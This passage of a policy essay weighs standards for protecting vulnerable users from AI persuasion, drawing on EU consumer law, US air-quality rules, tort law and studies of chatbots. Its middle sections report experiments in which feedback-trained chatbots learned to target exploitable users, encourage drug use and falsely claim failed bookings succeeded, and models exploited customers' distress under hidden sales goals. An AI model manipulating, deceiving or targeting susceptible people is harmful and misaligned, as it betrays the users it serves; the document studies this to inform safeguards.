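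Adults would be able to switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and daily streaks. A separate proposal, the EU Kids Act, would ban these features for children. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, acknowledged that such features can also harm adults. Virkkunen's reason for treating adults differently was that many of them like the features, for example streaks in apps for exercise or language learning. The trade-off is the same as with message B, and the Commission has resolved it differently for adults and children. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that enjoying a service does not mean wanting a company to keep testing how to hold one's attention. She adds that the Commission considered switching the features off by default for everyone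 but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

The proposal is not yet law. As of 12 November, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position. Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December that it was still unclear how they would shape it. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

Some critics want to change the definition of the average consumer instead of adding exceptions to it. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, recommends updating the definition. In a policy brief written before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026) recommended treating any exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of traders' duty of professional diligence. The MEP Christel Schaldemose told a parliamentary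 committee that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk.

She may well be right, but even if everyone is vulnerable sometimes, not everyone is vulnerable at the same time. Groups defined by fixed traits therefore work badly. A developer can instead define groups by temporary states, as the loan example does, but must then find out who is in which state.

### Sensitive groups in US air-quality law

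US lawmakers faced a similar choice over pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. When Congress wrote that requirement in 1970, the Senate committee explained that the protection extended to sensitive groups such as people with asthma. The agency was to consider a representative sample of the group rather than a single person in it.

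For its first limit on lead in air, for example, the agency chose young children as the sensitive group and took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child. It aimed to keep 99.5 per cent of children below that level. Blood lead varies among children who breathe the same air, so the agency calculated that the typical child had to stay at 15. It attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to sources other than air, such as food, which left 3 for air. It estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood, so it set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre. In *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the limit against a challenge from industry.

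The lead limit combines two of the formulas above by setting a quantile limit within a named group. It protects children more strictly than a limit set for the average American would, but it still leaves one child in 200 above the level the agency considered safe. It also shows that a public body can defend such a choice in court when it states the group, the share and the reasoning.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Neighbours breathe the same air, so the agency cannot clean it for the most sensitive child without cleaning it for everyone. An AI adviser can treat neighbours differently, for example by sending one a recommendation and the other a fact sheet. That weakens the excuse for leaving out the most sensitive person, at least when the adviser can tell who that person is. Smoke also isn't aimed at the child it will harm most, whereas a system trained to increase sales may learn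 which users give in.

### How many people a test needs

A distributional guarantee needs evidence about the tail of the population, and evidence about rare harms is expensive. Suppose the harm is a psychiatric emergency, and nobody in a random sample of n people suffers one after using the system. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which

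(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs 30,000 people with no cases. If one case occurs, it needs about 47,000.

These people have to belong to the group that the limit protects. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the public and the developer cannot recruit its members directly, it must screen 3 million people to find 30,000. Even a sample as large as the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues combined would contain only about 101 members of such a group, and finding no cases among them would show only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Recruiting through clinics or debt charities would require far less screening, but people who are already getting help may be less vulnerable than those who are not.

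The calculation also assumes that the emergency never happens without the system. If it happens to 1 in 1,000 people who receive only the baseline, the developer must compare two groups. The developer would then need about 540,000 people in each group to show that a message adds no more than 1 case per 10,000 people. Even then, a harmless message would pass only about half the time, because chance would often produce a few extra cases among the people who received it.

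Naming more groups means testing more people. If a developer tests 20 groups at 95 per cent confidence each, it can easily pass one by luck. Keeping the overall risk of a false pass at 5 per cent requires a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n, which means testing 60,000 people in each group, or 1.2 million altogether.

Common, milder harms are much easier to test for. The loan adviser's tolerance is 0.05, so a trial needs only 60 people per group (3/0.05), as long as none of them takes a bad loan. A developer can therefore realistically offer group-by-group guarantees, backed by trials, for everyday harms. For rare disasters, a trial before release will seldom be large enough. A popular chatbot quickly reaches 3 million people after release, but those are the people the guarantee was meant to protect.

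Quantile limits and limits on a worst-off share both require ranking individuals by added harm. Even with a larger sample, a trial can show only the average effect in a group that the researchers can identify. To rank individuals, the developer also needs a human model, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

### Groups that hide other groups

Whoever draws the groups can often decide the result. B passes if inexperienced borrowers and those in distress form one group, which has an average harm of 0.047, but fails if they are separate groups. If the developer sorts borrowers by age and each age band contains the same mix of types, every band has the same average harm as the whole population, and even C passes.

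An honest developer can make the same mistake. Suppose it cannot tell inexperienced users from distressed ones in its data. All 100 users in the combined group then appear to face a harm of 0.047, and so does the worst-off 1 per cent, whose real figure is 0.20. B would seem to pass whatever share the developer averaged over. Poor data makes people look more alike than they are, so it usually makes a system look safer for the worst off than it is.

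Group averages can also hide harm to people who belong to two groups at once. For example, a message might harm only users who are both under 25 and recently bereaved. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 25, 100 are bereaved and ten are both, and the message does 0.40 of harm to each of those ten, the average harm in each group of 100 is 0.04, so both groups pass. Treating every combination of characteristics as its own group solves this in principle, but ten yes-or-no characteristics already produce 1,024 combinations, most of them too small to test.

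An outside body could define the groups, as the EPA did with lead, so that the developer cannot choose definitions that suit it. The developer could add a limit on the worst-off tenth to protect large groups that the outside body missed. Small unnamed groups would still have little protection.

Finding out who belongs to a group also reduces people's privacy. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by the data-policy think tank CIPL, warns that extra rules for vulnerable groups have "real privacy costs". The Commission's proposal does not oblige traders to process more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. But a trader who never asks will seldom reach "reasonable certainty", so a duty that depends on knowledge gives traders a reason not to ask.

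A manipulation guarantee can partly avoid this problem. The developer needs to know who is in distress during the trial, where volunteers can agree to disclose it. It does not need to know this about its customers if it sends everyone only messages that passed for every group. The drawback is that no ordinary borrower receives B, because it failed for the ten.

### Heavy users and the people left out

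All these calculations count each user once. If vulnerable people use a system more than others, counting conversations gives a different answer. Suppose each of the ten borrowers in distress consults the adviser 20 times while everyone else consults it once, and the harm per conversation is the same as in the table of users. They then account for 200 of 1,190 conversations, or 17 per cent. B would fail a guarantee that exempts the worst 1 per cent of conversations, although it passes the same guarantee for users. Even the overall average for C rises from 0.0385 to 0.144, well over the tolerance.

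Counting users is better than counting conversations if the developer measures each person's harm over the whole period of use. If each conversation carried an independent 20 per cent chance of leading to a bad loan, someone who had 20 conversations would have a 99 per cent chance of ending up with at least one bad loan. A trial that tests a single conversation per person would miss this cumulative risk. Counting conversations gives heavy users more weight, but it does not show how much harm any one of them accumulates.

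The most serious objection to exempting a share of users is that, under a quantile limit, the exempt users are by definition those whom the message harms most. If a lottery instead picked 1 per cent of users to go unprotected each day, everyone would run the same small risk and might accept it in return for better advice. Under a quantile limit, a distressed borrower is left unprotected every time, for as long as the distress lasts. A system that profits from bad loans also has an incentive to concentrate its harm on the exempt users, because harming them does not breach the guarantee.

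A defender can respond by combining limits. The developer might promise that 99 per cent of users stay within 0.05 and that the average among the remaining 1 per cent stays within 0.25. B meets both conditions, with 0.03 and 0.20, and C fails both. The exempt users then have their own cap, so a system can no longer do them unlimited harm. The developer would still have to explain to the ten borrowers in distress why their limit is five times as high as everyone else's.

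## The case for protecting the most susceptible individual

The worst-case standard sets the same limit for the ten borrowers in distress as for everyone else, so a message passes only if even the person it would harm most stays within the tolerance. The loan adviser's figures are 0.20 for B and 0.70 for C, the same as when the developer checks each type of borrower separately. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the fact sheet, A, passes. The result would be the same with one borrower in distress instead of ten, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how common acute distress is or decide how small a group has to be before it stops counting. Promises of this form can work. Differential privacy, for example, limits what published statistics reveal about any person in the data, however unusual. But here 297 users lose a cheaper loan, and defenders of the promise have to explain why protecting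 ten people justifies that.

### A billion users

One answer is that ten people in a thousand become a great many when a system is popular. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The argument from scale runs:

1. A system has a billion users.
2. It gravely harms one user in a million.
3. So it gravely harms about a thousand people.
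4. A thousand grave harms are too many to accept.
5. A guarantee that covers the average user, or 99 per cent of users, allows them.
6. So the guarantee must cover every user.

The fifth step is right. Among a billion users, a thousand victims add only 0.000001 to the average harm, and a guarantee that exempts 1 per cent of users leaves out ten million people.

Vulnerable users are much more common than one in a million. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality. At the first rate, a billion conversations would include more than three million with signs of severe vulnerability. These figures count conversations rather than people, and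 risk rather than actual harm. The researchers expect the rates to vary between chatbots.

A trial before release would almost certainly be too small to detect a harm this rare. A sample as large as the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues combined has about a 1 per cent chance of including a susceptible person. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar calculation to forecast how likely a model is to receive a dangerous query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests ways of predicting the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. These methods extrapolate a model's behaviour on unusual queries, so a developer would still need evidence of how unusual people respond.

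The argument fails at its last step. If added harm means the added chance of one particular grave harm, the average and worst-case standards both cap the expected number of victims at the tolerance, ε, times the number of users. With a billion users, a tolerance of 0.05 allows up to 50 million expected victims. To cap the number at a thousand, the developer needs a tolerance of one in a million. The worst-case standard also limits how much of the risk can fall on the same few people. At a tolerance of one in a million, it rules out a message that is certain to harm a thousand susceptible users but allows one that exposes each of the billion users to a one-in-a-million risk.

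Scale also multiplies benefits. Vaccines cause a severe allergic reaction in roughly one recipient in a million, and health authorities still recommend them to whole populations because they prevent far more harm than they cause. Scale is therefore a good reason to set a very low tolerance for grave harms, but a defender of a limit for each individual also has to show that it matters who the victims are.

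### Training that finds the weak spot

It matters whether the system itself selects the most susceptible people. Developers often train chatbots on human approval, and a chatbot can win approval by changing the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues describe this as an incentive to influence people, which exists whenever a system's actions can affect its reward by changing the person. A system may never act on this incentive, for example because it wasn't trained long enough to learn how.

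Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would act on it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in four settings, including one where it played a therapist. Another copy of the model usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated this with new conversations.

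When every simulated user could be exploited, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. An AI therapist encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. A booking assistant told customers their tickets were booked when its booking tool had failed.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy chatbot's users exploitable, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. Notes at the start of each conversation described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to the 2 per cent and normal ones to nearly everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

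In a related run in which 10 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot told a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days that he needed a small dose to get through the week. When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him to stay off the drug.

The chatbot still learned to target exploitable users when the notes no longer contained the word "gullible". In one version, half the users were exploitable, and the notes distinguished them only by their liking red, while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target them faster than when the notes described character. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out which users were exploitable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those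 with the others.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the therapist's harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about tickets but began talking customers out of booking.

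These experiments show that training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in real products. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange. Llama-3-8B was far weaker than today's chatbots. Williams and colleagues found that the same kind of training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, but those models are old too. A stronger model could be better at spotting susceptible users, but its safety training could also be harder to undo.

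### Evidence from real users and newer models

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, using a million examples from real conversations. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily trained one received 28 per cent more hearts than a version trained without them. Its helpfulness score was 16 per cent lower, its safety score also fell, and it overused phrases such as "bye, sending love", because farewells tend to attract hearts. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers split their results by type of use but not by users' vulnerability, so they could not tell whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

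Real users sometimes reward harmful replies. In more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found more thumbs-up than usual where Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also higher than usual where a user had visibly adopted a false belief, but lower where a user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Training on approval does not necessarily make this worse. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which predict what people will approve of, to choose among up to 32 replies, the share of replies that risked such distortion barely changed.

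Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that a chatbot can target vulnerable people without any special training. They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

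To isolate targeting, the researchers compared customers who disclosed a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Among nine open models, the sales goal made replies more likely to use the customer's disclosure as leverage. The increase was 6.7 percentage points greater for customers in distress than for calm ones, and 10.4 points greater for customers short of money than for those who were not. Twelve of all 15 models targeted distress or money trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the sales goal, so developers can prevent this behaviour. The customers were invented, and the study did not measure whether the replies would have persuaded anyone.

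None of these studies trained a current model on real users' approval and then compared how it treated vulnerable people and everyone else. Together, though, they make each part of the process plausible: some users reward harmful replies, companies train on users' reactions, and models can adapt their tactics to a vulnerability. The argument from targeting is then:

1. Training for approval or sales rewards whatever works, including replies that work only on a susceptible few.
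2. A capable system can tell who those few are.
3. If they are few enough, a guarantee for the average user or for 99 per cent of users places no limit on the harm done to them.
4. So the people whom such a guarantee leaves out are those whom training is most likely to target.
5. Only a limit that covers every user prevents this.

The first four steps are a serious objection to exempting anyone. Naming protected groups in advance doesn't fully answer it, because the therapist chatbot could choose its targets by their favourite colour, and nobody would have listed people who like red. The fifth step goes too far. Averaging over the worst-off tenth of users would cap the average harm to a 2 per cent minority at 0.25, and the developer could also stop training on approval. A loan adviser that earns nothing from bad loans and does not learn from its customers has much less incentive to seek out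 the ten in distress.

### Grave harm to a few and small gains to many

Even if nobody targets the ten borrowers, they may object to bearing a serious risk so that others can save a little. Contractualism, a theory of what people owe one another, supports that objection. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every set of principles that allows it. He considers the strength of each individual's objection separately, so many weak objections do not add up to a strong one.

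Scanlon imagines a technician called Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

The loan example can be treated in the same way. Suppose, as before, that a cheaper loan saves £200 and a bad loan costs £2,000. The expected effect of message B on each type of user, compared with A, is then

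ordinary: 0.30 × £200 − 0.01 × £2,000 = +£40

inexperienced: 0.30 × £200 − 0.03 × £2,000 = £0

in distress: −0.20 × £2,000 = −£400

In total, the 1,000 users gain £32,000 from B. But a borrower in distress loses ten times as much from B as any ordinary borrower gains, so the contractualist withholds B.

Contractualism differs slightly from the worst-case standard because the contractualist also considers what others give up. If a cheaper loan saved £2,000 instead of £200, an ordinary borrower would gain £580 from B, and would have a stronger complaint about losing B than a borrower in distress would have about receiving it. The worst-case standard would still forbid B. Contractualism therefore supports that standard only where the harm to the most susceptible person outweighs what any other single person would lose.

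Maximin, a principle associated with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), recommends the arrangement under which the worst-off people do best. It also favours A, if the borrowers in distress are the worst off. But the worst-off people are not always the most easily harmed. A message that led a rich, gullible investor to lose half a fortune would fail the worst-case standard but could satisfy maximin, because the investor would still be much better off than most people. Maximin can also require more than the worst-case standard does. The bare fact sheet already meets the worst-case standard, but maximin requires adding a debt charity's phone number if that would help borrowers in distress.

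Rawls intended maximin for a society's basic institutions, not for every small decision. In a well-known objection to the principle, the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago that required a flight. Under maximin, the person should take the dull job because the plane might crash, but few people make decisions this way.

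Harsanyi's example suggests a powerful reply to the contractualist as well. People who do not yet know which type of borrower they will be have a 90 per cent chance of being ordinary, a 9 per cent chance of being inexperienced and a 1 per cent chance of being in distress. Their expected gain from B is

0.90 × £40 + 0.09 × £0 − 0.01 × £400 = £32.

Everyone in that position gains from allowing B, including those it later harms. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends a version of contractualism that judges policies by people's prospects before the outcomes are known. On this view, the borrowers harmed by B have no complaint if the risk was in their interest when the developer set the policy.

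But not everyone faces the same risk. Someone who has a chance p of being in distress, and would otherwise be an ordinary borrower, can expect to gain £40 × (1 − p) − £400 × p. That is positive only if p is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A person with a recurrent illness or an insecure job could easily face a higher risk, and would then be right to reject the policy even before knowing whether they will be in distress.

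The reply also depends on nobody knowing who the victims will be. If a borrower tells the adviser that she has just lost her job and cannot sleep, she can expect to lose £400 if it sends her B, so the adviser is no longer offering a gamble that favours everyone. The same is true of a system that has learned to single out susceptible users. Agreement in advance is therefore a much better defence of harm that falls unpredictably than of targeted harm. People also haven't actually agreed to the risk, and a company that relies on the consent they would have given could at least tell them about it.

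### The thin-skull rule

Lawyers sometimes suggest that the law already protects the most susceptible person. Under the thin-skull rule in English and American tort law, a wrongdoer is liable for the full harm to a victim, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. Because of an earlier injury, the classmate lost the use of his leg. The court held the boy who kicked him liable for all the harm, even though he could not have foreseen it.

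The rule that a wrongdoer must pay for harm to an unusually fragile person supports the worst-case standard only if it implies that the law expects everyone to avoid harming such people. It would then follow that an AI system should not send a message that would seriously harm the most fragile user.

The second step does not follow from the first. The thin-skull rule determines how much a wrongdoer owes, while other rules determine whether there was a wrong. In *Bourhill v. Young* (1943), a speeding motorcyclist died in a crash, and a pregnant woman who heard it from behind a tram suffered severe shock. The House of Lords rejected her claim because the motorcyclist could not have foreseen injuring her in that way. Lord Wright said that whether someone owes a duty of care generally depends on a normal degree of susceptibility, which is closer to the average standard.

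In the loan adviser example, if a court finds that the false deadline in C wronged a customer in distress, it can use the thin-skull rule to make the developer pay for everything she lost as a result, even if most customers would have lost much less. The rule does not apply to B if B is an honest recommendation made with reasonable care, because the customer has not been wronged.

Where it applies, the rule gives developers a reason to count harm to fragile people in full. But a company that expects to pay for all the harm a message causes may still send it if the profit would be greater. The worst-case standard forbids the message regardless of profit.

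The law expects more of someone who knows about a particular weakness. In *Paris v. Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with sight in only one eye was blinded when a chip of metal flew off a bolt he was hammering. The House of Lords held that his employer, who knew about his eyesight, should have considered giving him goggles even if workers with two good eyes did not need them. This duty of care applies to a known individual and does not require an employer to treat every worker as if they had one eye.

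### No single most susceptible person

A developer might hope to apply the worst-case standard by finding the most susceptible user and testing every message on that person. This relies on a hidden premise, that whatever is safe for the most susceptible person is safe for everyone. It holds only if there is some human model h* for which

D(m, h*) ≥ D(m, h) for every message m and every human model h.

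In the loan example, borrowers in distress are the most susceptible group because each of the three messages causes them at least as much added harm as it causes anyone else. A message that is safe for them is therefore safe for everyone.

Real people differ in too many ways for that. Suppose two users each say that something is badly wrong and nobody believes them. One is an anxious woman who has correctly noticed that her partner is lying to her. The other is a man who has begun to believe that his neighbours are spying on him. The adviser could tell them to trust their instincts, or suggest that they may be misreading the situation. These invented figures show the added harm of each reply compared with a neutral one:

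| User | "Trust your instincts" | "You may be misreading this" |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, and right | 0 | 0.20 |
| Developing a delusion | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Reassurance steadies an anxious user but feeds a delusional user's beliefs, while doubt weakens those beliefs but unsettles the anxious user. Neither is the most susceptible overall, because the message determines which of them is worse off. A developer who tested on only one kind of user would therefore approve a message that harms the other.

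Users' accounts suggest that the contrast is real. In posts analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one person says validation from ChatGPT improved a woman's mental health and life, while another reports no longer being able to tell what is real. These are anecdotes, and other things in these people's lives may explain the difference. Similar praise is common in the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages.

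The models that Jiang and colleagues tested also used different tactics for different vulnerabilities. They usually promised distressed customers emotional relief, and told customers short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. They most often presented the chatbot to isolated customers as someone to rely on. Customers who said they understood little were exploited slightly less often than those who claimed to know the subject, so an apparent weakness does not always attract more pressure.

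Safety checks are less reliable when their training examples don't cover a person's vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise exploitative sales pitches and measured how often it ranked an exploitative pitch above an ordinary one. It did so 84 per cent of the time when its training examples covered all four vulnerabilities in the study. The figure fell to 73 per cent when the examples left out the vulnerability being tested. Chance would give 50 per cent.

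Handing a decision back to the user is usually a safe reply, because it leaves the user's judgement intact. But Sharma and colleagues warn that putting empowerment first could harm people in acute crisis if it delays urgent help. In such cases, immediate safety should come first.

The worst-case standard still makes sense without a single most susceptible person, because the developer can look for the worst-off person separately for each message. But this takes much more work than testing on one fragile user, and each new kind of vulnerability in the model class can rule out messages that were safe for everyone else. In the table above, only the neutral reply passes at a tolerance of 0.05. There is also a proof that, with a wide enough class, the standard can forbid all influence.

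## The case for a guarantee fitted to each user

So far the loan adviser has sent everyone the same message, so protecting the ten borrowers in distress has meant withholding the recommendation from the other 990. Doctors avoid this trade-off by asking about allergies before prescribing penicillin and giving only allergic patients a different drug. Teachers also adapt, pushing one pupil and reassuring another. The user-fitted standard requires an AI system to adapt in the same way, keeping added harm within the tolerance for each user.

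If fitting the guarantee to each user works, nobody is worse off because someone else is protected. It also helps when no single person is the most susceptible to every reply. A system that could tell the anxious woman from the man developing a delusion could reassure her, at an added harm of 0, and raise doubts with him, at an added harm of 0.02. The worst-case standard forbids both replies.

### A policy that depends on the conversation

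Let x be the conversation so far, plus anything else the system may use, such as the user's stated age. A user-fitted policy chooses its next message based on x. If the loan adviser could always tell from x which type of borrower was asking, it could send the recommendation, B, to the 990 borrowers who are not in distress and the fact sheet, A, to the ten who are. All 297 users who stood to find a cheaper loan would still find one, and the expected number of bad loans would fall from 13.7 to 11.7.

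In practice x only makes some types more likely than others. One way to write the standard is to let the system send message m only if

P(D(m, h) > ε | x) ≤ δ.

Given the conversation so far, the chance that m would harm this user by more than the tolerance must be at most δ (delta), a small number that the developer chooses and should publish.

Capping the user's expected harm would be simpler, but it protects too little. When the adviser knows nothing about a user, the expected harm of a message is its average harm over all users, so the rule becomes the average standard again and allows even C, the message with the false deadline. The formula with δ also allows C when the adviser is sure it is talking to an ordinary borrower, because C does such a borrower only 0.02 of harm. The developer therefore still needs a separate ban on false deadlines.

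### Eight caught, two missed and fifty false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of users in distress and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among the adviser's 1,000 users, the expected numbers are:

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |

Only 8 of the 57.5 flags are right, or 14 per cent, though the detector is not especially bad. There are 99 users who are not in distress for every one who is, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones. If a tenth of users were in distress, 64 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right. If one in 10,000 were, about one flag in 600 would be right. For half the flags to be right at the original rate of one in a hundred, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.8 per cent of users who are not in distress.

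How much this matters depends on what a flag leads to. If the adviser rang a relative, six out of seven calls would be needless. If it just sends the fact sheet, the mistakes do little harm. Using the earlier figures for what a loan saves or costs, each of the eight borrowers caught avoids an expected loss of £400, and each of the 45 wrongly flagged ordinary borrowers gives up an expected £40. Users as a whole gain £33,400, compared with £32,000 when everyone gets B.

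The detector can even satisfy the worst-case standard if that standard applies to the policy as a whole. It has a 20 per cent chance of missing a borrower in distress, who then suffers 0.20 of harm. The expected harm to that borrower is therefore 0.04, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. Any detector that catches at least three-quarters of distressed users would meet the standard.

This result assumes that misses are random. If the detector always misses people who hide their distress, the added harm to them is still 0.20. Repeated use also raises the risk, as an independent 4 per cent risk on each of 20 visits gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one bad loan.

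### Asking, and being careful by default

The adviser could ask flagged users whether something is forcing them to decide quickly. Suppose 6 of the 8 in distress say yes, as do 5 of the 50 or so others. More than half of those who say yes are then in distress. But if the adviser sends B to everyone who says no, B reaches four of the ten borrowers in distress instead of two, and the average harm among the ten rises to 0.08, above the tolerance. Asking therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, unless the adviser stays cautious with people who say no.

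An adviser that is careful by default would instead make the error of withholding B from users who are not in distress. It would withhold B until the conversation gave it reason to think that the user was not in distress. With δ set at 0.5 per cent, it has to do this because a new user has a 1 per cent chance of being in distress. The chance is only 0.2 per cent for a user the detector has examined and not flagged.

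A more cautious detector might identify 95 per cent of borrowers in distress but also withhold B from 20 per cent of the others. Average harm to the distressed group would fall to 0.01, but 59 people would miss a cheaper loan instead of 15.

### How well chatbots recognise minors

A guarantee is easier to fit to a user's age than to their distress, because age changes slowly and people can prove it. OpenAI began predicting the age of ChatGPT's users in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including account age, the hours when someone is active and the age they state. When the prediction is uncertain, users get the safer version of ChatGPT by default. Adults given that version by mistake can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document.

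Since August, OpenAI has given users it believes are minors a separate product, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The product's rules forbid the chatbot to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system misclassified roughly 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so that error rate would leave some 12 million of them in the adult version. The figure does not show how many adults are placed in the teenage version, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some were. If minors make up a tenth of users and the system wrongly flagged 5 per cent of adults, about two-thirds of the users it flagged would be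 minors. The distress detector's flags are right far less often, mainly because users in distress are much rarer than minors.

Testers at Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of technology, had worse results. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that they spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and it replied with remarks about being 13. The system may need longer than a week because it relies partly on patterns of use, and a few test accounts cannot establish an error rate. But the safeguard did not use the age the testers had given in the conversation.

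Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. According to heise online's *Youth protection*, the company planned to block accounts that showed "subtle signs" of belonging to a minor. This is a crude way to fit protection to each user, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses the whole service.

### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

Fowler's colleagues also tested ChatGPT accounts identified as belonging to teenagers. On new accounts linked to a parent, they talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The tests triggered four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but Fowler says the testers saw alerts fail well after that period.

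Some of the failures came after detection. The testers ran many of the same prompts before and after the teenage version launched. Where clinicians thought a reply should mention a crisis service, the share naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. However, ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often, and it refused sexual role-play. Other changes to the chatbot in the same weeks could explain some of the difference.

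The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported similar problems in December. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes a harmful diet that the chatbot wrote for an account registered to a 13-year-old. When the researchers disguised risky prompts, the share of harmful responses rose to 82 per cent. That figure measures resistance to deliberate evasion more than everyday behaviour, but a teenager determined to lose weight might well rephrase a refused request.

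A guarantee fitted to each user works only if the system both recognises a user's vulnerability and responds well to it. A system that recognises 80 per cent of people in crisis and responds well to 60 per cent of those it recognises protects only 48 per cent of them. Choosing a good response is hard even when the system has recognised the crisis. Common Sense Media found that Claude offers crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but concluded that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

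For adults, OpenAI combines detection with consent and human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme, launched in May, that lets adults name a friend or relative for the company to notify if the user seems to be in serious trouble. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI must involve both an automated system and trained reviewers before it notifies anyone. Review should remove many false alarms, but it takes time and means strangers read some very private conversations.

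### What the law requires when the age is unknown

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but that count will not include people in crisis whom a chatbot missed. The law excludes customer-service bots, so it probably would not cover the loan adviser.

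The Commission published its proposal for the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Act's duties would cover AI companions and general chatbots and apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*. A chatbot would therefore have to treat a user of unknown age as a child, whereas the Californian rules for minors allow it to treat that user as an adult.

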